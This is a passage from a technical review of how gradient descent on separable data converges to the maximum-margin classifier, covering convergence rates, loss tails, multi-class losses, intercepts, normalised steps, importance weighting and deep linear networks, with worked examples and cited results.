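A slight change to the data shows why the theorem includes the words "almost every". With the points $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the solution is again $(1,0)$ and both points have a margin of exactly 1, but the second has a dual weight of zero. No finite $\tilde w$ can satisfy $\eta e^{-\tilde w\cdot z}=0$. The second point keeps increasing $w_2$ and the first never reduces it, so $w_2$ grows like $\ln\ln t$. That is still negligible next to $\ln t$, so the direction converges to the same limit, a little more slowly. Datasets like this have probability zero if the inputs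 come from a continuous distribution. Soudry and colleagues left them out of the conference version of their paper and covered them in the longer journal version of 2018.

### A fast loss and a slow direction

The training loss falls like $1/t$. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives a short proof for gradient flow on the average exponential loss $\mathcal L$. Suppose that no input is longer than 1 and that the maximum normalised margin is $\gamma$. The length of the gradient is $\mathcal L$ times the length of a weighted average of the $z_n$, and any such average has a length between $\gamma$ and 1. Under gradient flow, $\mathcal L$ falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so $1/\mathcal L$ rises at a rate between $\gamma^2$ and 1. With $\mathcal L_0$ as the initial loss,

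$$\frac{1}{1/\mathcal L_0+t}\ \le\ \mathcal L(t)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1/\mathcal L_0+\gamma^2t}.$$

The direction converges much more slowly than the loss. A loss of $1/t$ requires margins of only about $\log t$, so the weights grow logarithmically. The error in the direction is the bounded residual divided by the length of the weights, so the distance between $w/\|w\|$ and its limit shrinks like $1/\log t$, as does the gap in the normalised margin. The cosine of the angle between $w$ and its limiting direction approaches 1 faster, like $1-c/\log^2t$ for some constant $c$, because a cosine is flat near zero.

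Soudry and colleagues used a single training point to show that the rate $1/\log t$ cannot be improved in general. If the point is $(1,0)$, the gradient for the second weight is always zero, so that weight keeps its starting value. Starting from $(0,2)$, gradient flow gives the weights $(\ln(t+1),2)$ at time $t$. At $t=10^6$ they still point about 8 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction.

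They also ran gradient descent on sixteen points, made up of the two crosses and two circles used earlier to explain margins and twelve random points farther from the boundary. The weights grew logarithmically, the loss fell like $1/t$, and the angle and margin gap shrank at the predicted slow rate. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, made no qualitative difference. With Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight separately, the weights ended up pointing in a different direction on a stretched version of the data.

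A rate of $1/\log t$ would be of little practical use if a classifier needed the exact limit to predict well. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, asked how soon most examples have a decent margin, and the answer is far more encouraging. Consider gradient flow from zero with the exponential loss, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average loss at some moment. The maximum-margin direction achieves a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ at length $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma$. Gradient flow on a convex loss never moves away from a point whose loss is lower than its own, so the weights cannot be longer than twice that length. At the same time, at most a share $p$ of the examples can have a loss above $\varepsilon/p$, and the rest have a margin of at least $\ln(p/\varepsilon)$. Dividing the margin by the length gives

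$$\text{normalised margin}\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln(p/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\quad\text{for all but a share } p \text{ of the examples.}$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.01$. At time $10^8$ the average loss is at most $10^{-4}$, and with $p=0.01$ the formula guarantees a normalised margin of $\gamma/4$ on 99% of the examples. The general $1/\log t$ rate alone would guarantee a positive margin on every example only after time at least about $e^{100}$, or $10^{43}$.

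Shamir used this to bound the error on new data. If the distribution behind the data is itself separable with margin $\gamma$, the error rate after time $T$ with $m$ training examples is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2T}+\frac{1}{\gamma^2m},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee stops improving once $T$ is about $m$, and it never gets worse. Most of the benefit thus comes from reaching a reasonable margin, and the endless final approach to the maximum can improve a bound of this kind only by a constant factor. Real data often violate the assumption, since some examples in the population may be mislabelled or ambiguous even when the training set happens to be separable.

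The weights can also point roughly in the maximum-margin direction early in training. In Bao's simulations, the cosine of the angle between the two levelled off while the norm of the weights was still small. The accompanying theorem proves alignment only up to a cosine that is typically about $\sqrt\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.01$ that is 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees, so the proof explains only part of the alignment in the simulations.

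### Rising test loss and falling test error

A longer weight vector makes a classifier more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. Suppose $\hat w$ misclassifies a test example with a margin of $-a$. After $t$ steps, the margin of that example is about $-a\log t$. For a large negative margin, the logistic loss is nearly the absolute value of the margin, so the loss on this example grows like $a\log t$, which is enough on its own to make the total test loss rise forever.

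The test error can fall while the test loss rises. In the two-point problem, a test example at $(-0.5,0)$ with label $+1$ is misclassified throughout, and its logistic loss grows from about 3.5 after a thousand steps to 6.9 after a million. A second test example at $(0.05,-0.5)$, also with label $+1$, has a score of about $0.05\ln t-0.28$, which turns positive at around step 256. The classifier goes from two errors to one, while its average test loss keeps rising.

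The exponential loss would rise much faster. For the first example, it would be about $\sqrt t$, or 32 after a thousand steps and 1,000 after a million. Training with either loss leads to the same boundary, but the exponential loss penalises the remaining mistakes much more heavily.

Practitioners often watch the loss on a validation set, which is data held out from training, and stop training when it begins to rise. Soudry and colleagues advised them to watch the validation error instead. To illustrate this, they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using cross-entropy and stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

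| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 4% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.2% | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.07% | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0% | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 0% | 8.9% |

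Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Early stopping based on validation loss would have ended training near the start. The last layer's weights kept growing, but more and more slowly, roughly as the linear theory suggests.

The run does not test the theorem, however, because the network is not linear, all of its layers changed during training, and the table does not include the margin, the quantity the theorem is about. Most of the improvement also came too early. Of the 3.5-percentage-point drop in validation error, 3.3 points came before epoch 400, when the network still made a few training errors. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with the training error at zero, the validation error changed by only 0.02 points, or two images in ten thousand. The training loss also fell faster than $1/t$, by a factor of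 more than 3,000 while the number of epochs rose 80-fold.

The theorem does apply exactly to deep ReLU networks in one restricted case. In this case, gradient descent trains a single layer and keeps the others fixed, whereas ordinary training changes all the layers at once. The loss also goes to zero, and after some point no unit switches on or off for any training example. The output for each training example is then a linear function of the trained weights, and the direction of those weights converges to the corresponding maximum-margin direction.

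### More than two classes

Cross-entropy with $K$ classes leads to the same kind of limit. Each class has its own weight vector, and Soudry and colleagues showed that

$$w_k(t)=\hat w_k\log t+\rho_k(t)$$

with bounded residuals for almost every separable data set. The vectors $\hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_K$ solve the $K$-class hard-margin problem, also known as the $K$-class support vector machine.

The proof rewrites the problem to resemble the two-class case. It joins the $K$ weight vectors into one long vector. For each example $x_n$ and each wrong class $k$, it builds a vector of the same length with $x_n$ in the block of the correct class, $-x_n$ in the block of class $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of this vector with the long weight vector is the correct class's score minus the score of class $k$. Each pair of an example and a wrong class therefore acts like one training point,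 and the support vectors are the pairs for which this difference is exactly 1. With $K=2$, the solution is $\hat w_1=\hat w/2$ and $\hat w_2=-\hat w/2$, which gives the same boundary as before.

One step of this proof is still open. The proof assumes that some vector $\tilde w$ solves the multi-class form of the equation $\eta e^{-\tilde w\cdot z_n}=\alpha_n$. Such a vector exists for almost every two-class data set, but with more classes the $K-1$ vectors built from one example all contain the same input, so they cannot vary independently as the two-class points can. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* (Ravi, Scott and colleagues, including Soudry, 2024) points out this assumption and states the missing step as a conjecture. The conjecture held in all 2,000 random data sets that Ravi and colleagues tested, which had three to six classes and two to six input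 dimensions.

Given that assumption, they extended the result from cross-entropy to a wider group of losses, which depend only on the gaps between scores and treat all classes alike. Write $u_k$ for the gap between the correct score and the score of wrong class $k$. Three members of the group are

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_k e^{-u_k}\Big),\qquad \sum_k e^{-u_k},\qquad \sum_k\log(1+e^{-u_k}).$$

These are cross-entropy, the multi-class exponential loss and PairLogLoss. All three have exponential tails and lead to the same $K$-class support vector machine. Unlike the two-class theorem, the multi-class theorem requires the loss to be convex, and nobody has yet shown whether that condition is necessary.

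### What an intercept changes

If the intercept $b$ (the bias term) comes from a constant 1 in every input, gradient descent minimises $\|w\|^2+b^2$ in the limit, whereas the textbook support vector machine minimises only $\|w\|^2$.

The difference can be large. If a cross lies at $x=4$ and a circle at $x=-1$ on a line, the textbook boundary is halfway between them, at $x=1.5$. Minimising $w^2+b^2$ instead gives $w=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, which puts the boundary at $x=1$, closer to the circle. The circle then has a margin of 1 and the cross a margin of 1.5, so the circle is the only support vector.

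The step size of the intercept affects this result. Giving the intercept a step size $\eta'$ of its own has the same effect as appending the constant $\sqrt{\eta'/\eta}$ in place of 1, and the limit then minimises

$$\|w\|^2+\frac{\eta}{\eta'}\,b^2.$$

The intercept's step size can affect which classifier training produces, as well as how fast it trains. In the example, halving the intercept's step size moves the boundary to 0.5, while raising it to at least 1.5 times the weights' step size returns the boundary to the midpoint. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the cross-entropy theorem to an intercept with its own step size.

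### Data that no line can separate

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, removed the assumption that the data are separable. They divided the training set into two parts. An example belongs to the first part if some weight vector classifies it correctly and puts no example in the data set on the wrong side, though other examples may lie exactly on the boundary. Any vector that gets one of the remaining examples right gets another one wrong.

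On the conflicting examples, the loss has an ordinary finite minimum $\bar v$. On the separable part, there is a maximum-margin direction $\bar u$ among those directions that do not affect the scores of the conflicting examples. Gradient descent approaches the ray

$$\bar v+r\,\bar u,\qquad r\ge 0,$$

and travels outwards along it, with $r$ growing like $\log t$. The ray starts at $\bar v$, not at the origin. Since $\bar v$ is finite, the direction of the weights still converges to $\bar u$.

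For example, suppose the point $(1,0)$ occurs once with label $+1$, and $(0,1)$ occurs three times, twice with label $+1$ and once with $-1$. The copies of $(0,1)$ have conflicting labels, so they determine the second weight. Under the logistic loss, $w_2$ converges to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, which gives a predicted probability of two thirds for the label $+1$, matching its share of the three copies. Under the exponential loss, $w_2$ converges to half that value, 0.35, because this loss gives more weight to the misclassified example. The first weight grows like $\ln t$ under both losses, so the weight vector converges in direction to $(1,0)$.

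The logistic and exponential losses therefore give the same direction here but different offsets. When the classes overlap so much that the separable part is empty, the weights converge to the finite minimum $\bar v$. There is then no margin to maximise, and the two losses can produce different boundaries.

The proof draws on earlier work on AdaBoost. It follows the logarithm of the training loss, which falls steadily even where the loss itself is almost flat. For the exponential loss on $n$ separable examples with inputs no longer than 1, this leads to

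$$\Big\|\frac{w}{\|w\|}-\bar u\Big\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2+2\ln n}{\gamma\,\|w\|}.$$

The bound shows how the convergence rate depends on the number of examples and the margin, which the simple statement $1/\log t$ leaves out. Ji and Telgarsky acknowledge that it gives a slower rate than the one Soudry and colleagues proved for separable data. They published the work at a conference in 2019 under a new title, *The implicit bias of gradient descent on nonseparable data*.

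### One limit for both losses

Soudry and colleagues concluded from their theorem that the part of the loss outside the tail does not affect the implicit bias. The logistic and exponential losses behave very differently on data that is not linearly separable, but both lead to the maximum margin on separable data. In terms of the proof, the shape of the loss at small and negative margins affects the weights only while some margins are still small. This effect is contained in the bounded residual $\rho(t)$, so it does not change the limiting direction of the weights as $\hat w\log t$ grows.

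This reasoning justified the common practice of proving a theorem for the exponential loss, where the algebra is easier, and expecting it to hold for cross-entropy. It relies on an exponential tail, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* soon examined other tails and step-size schedules. It also relies on steps small enough to keep the loss from rising. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) later removed that restriction for logistic regression by proving the same maximum-margin limit for steps so large that the loss sometimes rises.

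## 2018–2021: how the shape of the loss affects the limit and the speed

Soudry and colleagues proved their theorem for losses with an exponential tail, which left open whether losses with other tails also lead to the maximum margin, and whether any of them reach it faster. The theorem also gave no obvious reason to choose between cross-entropy and the exponential loss, since both have the same limit when steps are small. Mor Shpigel Nacson and colleagues studied the questions about tails in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

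### Which tails lead to the maximum margin

Suppose the weights have length $g$ and a fixed direction, and two training examples have margins $g$ and $1.5g$. The table gives the second example's push on the weights, $-\ell'(q)$ at margin $q$, as a fraction of the first's.

| Steepness $-\ell'(q)$ | $g=10$ | $g=100$ | $g=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-q}$ | 0.0067 | $2\times10^{-22}$ | $7\times10^{-218}$ |
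| $q^{-\ln q}$ | 0.13 | 0.020 | 0.0031 |
| $q^{-2}$ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Under the exponential tail, the example farther from the boundary soon stops mattering. The second tail is much heavier, but it still falls faster than any fixed power of $q$, and the far example's share shrinks to zero. For the loss $1/q$, in the third row, the fraction is $(1/1.5)^2$ at every length, so the far example keeps its influence.

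In general, if the steepness is $e^{-f(q)}$, the fraction is $e^{-(f(1.5g)-f(g))}$. If $f$ grows faster than every multiple of $\ln q$, without oscillating, the difference in the exponent grows without bound. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin matter, and the limit is the maximum-margin direction for the same reason as under the exponential loss. With a polynomial tail, every example contributes to the limit, which is usually not the maximum-margin direction.

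Nacson and colleagues proved that these "super-polynomial" tails lead to the maximum margin if the weights and the gradients each converge in direction. They proved the same result without that assumption for losses whose steepness has the form $e^{-q^\nu}$ with $\nu>1/4$.

### How poor the margin can be

Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, constructed a data set on which a polynomial tail does badly. It has many copies of the point $(0.1,0.1)$ and a single point $(0.6,-0.8)$, all with label $+1$. Copying a point does not move any boundary, so the maximum margin is 0.136 however many copies there are. The loss $1/q$ leads to a different direction, which depends on the number of copies:

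| Copies of $(0.1,0.1)$ | Limiting margin, exponential loss | Limiting margin, loss $1/q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.136 | 0.0096 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.136 | 0.00099 |

The copies together outweigh the single point and turn the boundary until it almost touches that point. For the loss $q^{-b}$ and $n$ examples, the margin on this data set is of order $n^{-1/(b+1)}$, which shrinks more slowly with $n$ when $b$ is larger. No data set with the same maximum margin gives a worse order.

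Only a few examples end up with very small margins. With a million copies, the single point has a margin of 0.001, but each copy has 0.14. Shamir proved that this holds generally. Under a polynomial tail, for any fixed share below 100%, at least that share of the training set ends up with margins of at least a constant fraction of the maximum.

For any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, Ji and colleagues also connected gradient descent to training with explicit penalties. Let $\bar w(B)$ be the weights with the lowest loss among those of length at most $B$. On separable data, if either $\bar w(B)/B$ or the direction of gradient descent converges, the other converges to the same limit. The 2003 results of Rosset and colleagues on vanishing penalties therefore also describe plain gradient descent.

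Part of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, a small gradient step never moves the weights away from a point with a lower loss. The weights therefore cannot move away from $\bar w(B)$ while their length is less than $B$. If gradient descent settled on a direction $u$ but $\bar w(B)$ kept pointing elsewhere as $B$ grew, the weights would pass their closest point to $\bar w(B)$ before reaching length $B$ and then move away from it, which is impossible.

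A limiting direction does not always exist. Ji and colleagues built a convex, decreasing loss that switches between $e^{-q}$ and $1/q$ infinitely often, with switching points so far apart that the direction swings back and forth forever.

### Why the exponential tail is the fastest with fixed steps

Nacson and colleagues showed that, with fixed steps, no other tail in a broad family improves on the $1/\log t$ rate of the exponential tail. They found this surprising and had no intuitive explanation, but a rough calculation with the steepness $e^{-q^\nu}$ suggests one. The exponential tail has $\nu=1$, and a larger $\nu$ gives a lighter tail, which falls faster.

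When the weights have length $g$, one step lengthens them by roughly $e^{-g^\nu}$. Reaching length $g$ therefore takes about $e^{g^\nu}$ steps, so after $t$ steps the length is about $(\ln t)^{1/\nu}$, which grows more slowly when the loss has a lighter tail.

The direction can be wrong for two reasons. First, training never changes any component of the starting weights that is orthogonal to every training input, and the effect of that component on the direction shrinks only like $1/g$. Second, the support vectors' contributions to the gradient must settle into the ratio of their dual weights, which requires the values of $q^\nu$ at their margins to differ by some constant $c$. Since $q^\nu$ has slope $\nu g^{\nu-1}$ at $g$, the margins differ by $c/(\nu g^{\nu-1})$. Dividing by the length of the weights gives an error of $c/(\nu g^\nu)$, or $c/(\nu\ln t)$.

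| Steepness | Length of weights | Error from the start | Error from the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-\sqrt q}$ (heavier) | $(\ln t)^2$ | $1/(\ln t)^2$ | $2/\ln t$ |
| $e^{-q}$ | $\ln t$ | $1/\ln t$ | $1/\ln t$ |
| $e^{-q^2}$ (lighter) | $\sqrt{\ln t}$ | $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$ | $1/(2\ln t)$ |

The entries leave out constants that depend on the data and the starting point. With a heavier tail, the error from the starting point shrinks faster, but the error from imbalance among the support vectors shrinks more slowly. At $\nu=1$ the two errors have the same order. In the earlier example, with a single training point at $(1,0)$ and weights starting from $(0,2)$, the angle to the limit at time $10^6$ is about 8 degrees under the exponential loss and 27 degrees under the lighter-tailed loss with steepness $e^{-q^2}$.

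The advantage is one of worst-case order. From a start at zero, a light tail can have the smaller error.

### Larger steps as the loss falls

Gradient descent with fixed steps is slow because its steps shrink along with the loss. The exponential loss offers an easy remedy, since its steepness equals the loss itself. Dividing the gradient by the total loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(w)}{\mathcal L(w)}=\sum_n p_n z_n,\qquad p_n=\frac{e^{-q_n}}{\sum_m e^{-q_m}},$$

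where $z_n=y_nx_n$ as before. The shares $p_n$ add up to 1, so the right side is a weighted average of the training examples. Call it $v$. As before, its length lies between the maximum margin $\gamma$ and 1 if no input is longer than 1. Normalised gradient descent takes steps $\eta_t v$, which do not fade as the loss vanishes. Dividing by the length of the gradient instead of the loss changes a step by a factor of at most $1/\gamma$.

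Nacson and colleagues chose $\eta_t=1/\sqrt{t+1}$ and proved that the gap to the maximum margin shrinks like $\log t/\sqrt t$. To see where this rate comes from, start from $w=0$ with $n$ examples, so that the total loss is $n$. Each step lowers the logarithm of the loss by at least $\eta_t\|v_t\|^2-\tfrac12\eta_t^2\|v_t\|^2$. The smallest margin is at least minus the logarithm of the total loss, which gives

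$$\min_n q_n\ \ge\ \sum_t\eta_t\|v_t\|^2-\tfrac12\sum_t\eta_t^2\|v_t\|^2-\ln n .$$

The weight vector has length at most $\sum_t\eta_t\|v_t\|$, and every $\|v_t\|$ is at least $\gamma$, so the first sum divided by this length contributes at least $\gamma$. The other two terms account for any shortfall below $\gamma$. With a constant $\eta$, the second sum grows as fast as the weights and leaves a fixed error, much as in boosting with votes of constant size. With $\eta_t=1/\sqrt{t+1}$, the second sum grows like $\log t$ and the weights grow like $\sqrt t$, so this error tends to zero.

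Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, removed most of this error by tracking the shares $p_n$ as well as the weights. A step $\eta v$ raises the margin of example $n$ by $\eta\,z_n\cdot v$, so it multiplies that example's share by $e^{-\eta z_n\cdot v}$ before rescaling. AdaBoost updates its example weights in the same way. These updates also gradually solve the dual problem, which is to choose the shares that make the weighted average $v$ as short as possible. The minimum length is $\gamma$, and the dual weights of the support vectors, rescaled to sum to 1, achieve it.

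For the exponential loss and any constant $\eta\le1$, they showed that $\|v_t\|$ never increases and that each step lowers the logarithm of the loss by at least

$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(\|v_t\|^2+\|v_{t+1}\|^2\big).$$

Over many steps these decreases add up to nearly the whole of $\sum_t\eta\|v_t\|^2$. The only part missing is half of the first term, which is at most $\tfrac12$. With $\eta=1$ this leads to

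$$\text{normalised margin}\ \ge\ \gamma-\frac{1+\ln n}{\gamma\,t}.$$

In the earlier example with the points $(1,2)$ and $(1,-0.5)$, fixed steps need about $10^{12}$ iterations to bring the normalised margin within 1% of its maximum. Normalised steps with $\eta=0.2$ need about 140, because the first weight grows by 0.2 at every step while the second settles at 0.55. By then, the equivalent step size for the original gradient is more than $10^{11}$. This step size grows exponentially during training, and Ji and Telgarsky note that practitioners rarely use such steps.

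They also proved a $1/t$ rate for the margin under the logistic loss, but the fast phase begins only after $(256\ln n)^2/\gamma^2$ steps, which is about 300 million for a thousand examples and $\gamma=0.1$. Their $1/t$ rate for the direction of the weights holds only for the exponential loss.

For ordinary fixed steps and the exponential loss, the same analysis gives an error in the direction of order $\ln n/\ln t$, and the factor $\ln n$ does occur on some datasets. Suppose the data are one point at $(0.1,0)$ and $n-1$ copies of $(0.2,0.2)$, all labelled positive. The maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$, and the only support vector is $(0.1,0)$. The copies still dominate the gradient early in training and increase the second weight to at least $\ln(n/2)$. The support vector's second coordinate is zero, so its gradient never reduces that weight.

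Nacson and colleagues tried normalised steps on neural networks trained with cross-entropy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a two-layer network had a test error of 1.4%, against 1.91% with ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer network had a test error of 6.93%, against 7.75% for stochastic gradient descent without momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 4.45% with them. Normalised steps reduced the training loss faster and gave lower test error than plain gradient descent, but these runs do not establish that larger margins were the reason.

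### Where cross-entropy and the exponential loss differ

The logistic push on the weights, $1/(1+e^q)$, equals the exponential push, $e^{-q}$, multiplied by the probability that the logistic model assigns to the correct label, $1/(1+e^{-q})$.

| Margin $q$ | Push, exponential loss | Push, logistic loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00674 | 0.00669 | 1.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −5 | 148 | 0.99 | 149 |

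The difference between the exponential and logistic losses matters most for mislabelled examples. Suppose that 999 examples have a margin of 3 and one mislabelled example has a margin of −5. Each example's influence on the gradient is weighted by the size of the loss's derivative with respect to its margin. Under the exponential loss, the 999 examples have a combined weight of about 50, while the mislabelled example has a weight of about 148. Under the logistic loss, the corresponding weights are about 47 and 0.99.

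If an example is labelled correctly but misclassified at the start, the exponential loss corrects the mistake sooner than the logistic loss. Under gradient flow on a single example with an input of length 1 and a starting margin of −5, the margin reaches zero at time 1 with the exponential loss and at time 6 with the logistic loss. The difference almost disappears by time 1,000, when the margins are 6.91 and 6.90. Discrete steps weaken the early advantage, because the step-size condition $\eta<1/\mathcal L(w(0))$ requires tiny steps when the initial exponential loss is large. For one example at margin −5, $\eta$ must be below 0.007.

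The differences do not fade on data that no boundary separates. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, had explained boosting in terms of standard statistical principles, including maximum likelihood, the principle behind logistic regression. The connection shows up in the ideal score for an input whose label is $+1$ with probability $p$. The expected exponential loss of a score $s$ is $pe^{-s}+(1-p)e^{s}$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

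$$s_{\text{exp}}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad\text{while the logistic loss gives}\qquad s_{\text{log}}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p=0.9$, the ideal score is 1.10 under the exponential loss and 2.20 under cross-entropy. The cross-entropy score is the log-odds of the label and the exponential score is half that, so a classifier flexible enough to reach the ideal score everywhere would have the same boundary under either loss.

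A linear classifier usually lacks that flexibility. Suppose a line has 100 crosses at $x=1$, 100 circles at $x=-1$ and one stray circle at $x=5$, and we fit a score $wx+b$. The exponential loss is lowest at $w=0.65$ and $b=-0.20$, which puts the boundary at $x=0.31$. The logistic loss is lowest at $w=3.68$ and $b=-0.21$, which puts it at $x=0.06$. The intercepts are almost equal, but minimising the exponential loss requires a much smaller slope to limit the very large penalty at $x=5$, and this moves the boundary towards the crosses. A new cross at $x=0.2$ would be misclassified only under the exponential loss.

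Limits on separable data therefore give no reason to prefer either loss, but the logistic loss is more robust to bad labels. Ji and colleagues noted that their analysis does not distinguish the two, although the logistic loss and cross-entropy dominate in practice. They asked whether the bounded slope of the logistic loss fully explains this.

### Other losses for several classes

With more than two classes, a loss can limit the push of a misclassified example in more than one way. For losses that depend only on the gaps $u_k$ between the correct score and the wrong ones, Ravi and colleagues called the tail exponential if, once all the gaps are large, the steepness $-\partial\psi/\partial u_i$ of the loss $\psi$ satisfies

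$$c\,\Big(1-\sum_k e^{-u_k}\Big)e^{-u_i}\ \le\ -\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial u_i}\ \le\ c\,e^{-u_i}$$

for every wrong class $i$ and some constant $c$. For the multi-class exponential loss the steepness is exactly $e^{-u_i}$. For cross-entropy it is $e^{-u_i}/(1+\sum_k e^{-u_k})$, and for PairLogLoss $e^{-u_i}/(1+e^{-u_i})$. All three lie between the two bounds with $c=1$, which is why they share a limit.

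The three losses differ on misclassified examples, as the two-class losses do. With three classes and both gaps at −5, the steepness for each wrong class is 148 under the exponential loss, 0.99 under PairLogLoss and 0.50 under cross-entropy. Cross-entropy limits the total steepness over all the wrong classes to 1. PairLogLoss limits the steepness for each wrong class to 1, so with 1,000 classes the total can approach 999.

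Ravi and colleagues left the multi-class case open for losses with other tails. Later work has used the same family of losses for related questions. In *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification*, Schliserman and Koren (2025) bounded the error on new data, with rates that depend on the geometry of $\psi$ as a function of the gaps. *The Implicit Bias of Hyperbolic Representation Learning for Multiclass Data* (2026) applies the framework to representations in hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature.

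### Why reweighting examples can fail

Practitioners often multiply the loss of some examples by a weight, for example to make up for a rare class. If the model can separate the data, this may have little lasting effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions strongly early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the share of images classified as dogs no longer followed the weights. For each weighting, they took a majority vote over nine random initialisations. On an average test image, 82% of these votes agreed on the label, compared with 78% agreement among initialisations trained with the same class weights.

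The exponential tail explains this for linear classifiers. A weight of 256 turns the loss $e^{-q}$ into $256\,e^{-q}\approx e^{-(q-5.5)}$, which is the same as lowering the margin by about 5.5. This fixed shift becomes negligible as margins grow without bound. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 256 is equivalent to 256 copies of the example, and copies do not change the maximum-margin boundary.

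Weights do affect the path towards the limit. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that reweighting preserves the $1/\log t$ rate, with a constant that grows with the mismatch between the chosen weights and the dual weights. In the two-point example, a weight of 256 on the point $(1,-0.5)$ makes the model's second parameter settle at −1.66 instead of 0.55. With the dual weights, 0.2 and 0.8, the two points' pushes on that parameter cancel from the first step, so gradient descent started from zero stays exactly in the maximum-margin direction. But finding the dual weights requires solving the hard-margin problem.

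On non-separable data, class weights also change the finite part of the solution, because the margins of conflicting examples stay bounded. An explicit penalty on the size of the network's parameters has a similar effect, since it stops the margins from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of the class weights' influence, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not limit the size of the parameters, did not restore it.

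Wang and colleagues changed the tail instead. For a loss that falls like $q^{-\alpha}$ and example weights $a_n$, they showed that gradient descent converges to the direction

$$\arg\min_{\|u\|=1}\ \sum_n\frac{a_n}{(u\cdot z_n)^{\alpha}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\cdot z_n>0\ \text{ for every } n .$$

With a polynomial-tailed loss, the weights still affect the limit. In the data set with 10,000 copies of $(0.1,0.1)$, giving the single point $(0.6,-0.8)$ a weight of 10,000 raises that point's limiting margin under the loss $1/q$ from 0.0096 to 0.41. The weights work because the polynomial tail is sensitive to large numbers of similar examples, which is also why its margin was poor before.

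They also analysed a two-class problem with very high-dimensional inputs, where one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other but both are equally common in the test data. Under their assumptions, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8. With the loss $1/q$, the test error tends to zero as the training set grows, provided that examples of the rare class are weighted by about $\tau^3$ instead of the usual $\tau$.

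The cube comes from minimising $\sum_n a_n/m_n$ over the margins $m_n$ with the length of the classifier's weights fixed. In so many dimensions the training inputs are almost at right angles to each other, so their margins can vary almost independently, and fixing the length of the weights roughly fixes $\sum_n m_n^2$. The minimum then has $m_n$ proportional to $a_n^{1/3}$. A class with $\tau$ times fewer examples needs margins $\tau$ times larger to influence the boundary equally, which requires an example weight $a_n$ of $\tau^3$.

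Neural networks trained with the reweighted polynomial loss beat those trained with reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Both data sets had a deliberate mismatch between training and test conditions, so the results support using polynomial tails to correct such a mismatch, but not for classification in general.

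## 2018–2020: the extension to deep networks

Each weight in a linear classifier contributes to the score separately, but the layers of a deep network multiply one another, so the gradient of the score with respect to one layer's weights depends on the current weights of all the others. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups worked out how much of the linear theory still holds for deep networks.

### Deep linear networks

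The simplest deep network has no ReLU units or other nonlinear parts. Its output is

$$f(x)=W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1x=\beta\cdot x,$$

where the matrix $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and the vector $\beta$ is their product. Such a network can represent every linear classifier and nothing else. But gradient descent adjusts the layers instead of $\beta$, so it may approach a different classifier.

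*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared two designs under the exponential loss. In a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, $\beta$ turns towards the ordinary maximum-margin direction at any depth. In a convolutional network, where each layer slides a filter along its input, $\beta$ tends to use only a few frequencies of the input signal.

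The difference comes from how cheaply the layers can produce a given $\beta$. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the weights of both networks approach a stationary point of the same problem, which is to minimise the sum of all squared weights while keeping every margin at least 1. In a fully connected network, $\|\beta\|$ is at most the product of the layers' norms. For a fixed product, the sum of squares is smallest when all $L$ norms are equal, so the cheapest weights cost

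$$L\,\|\beta\|^{2/L}.$$

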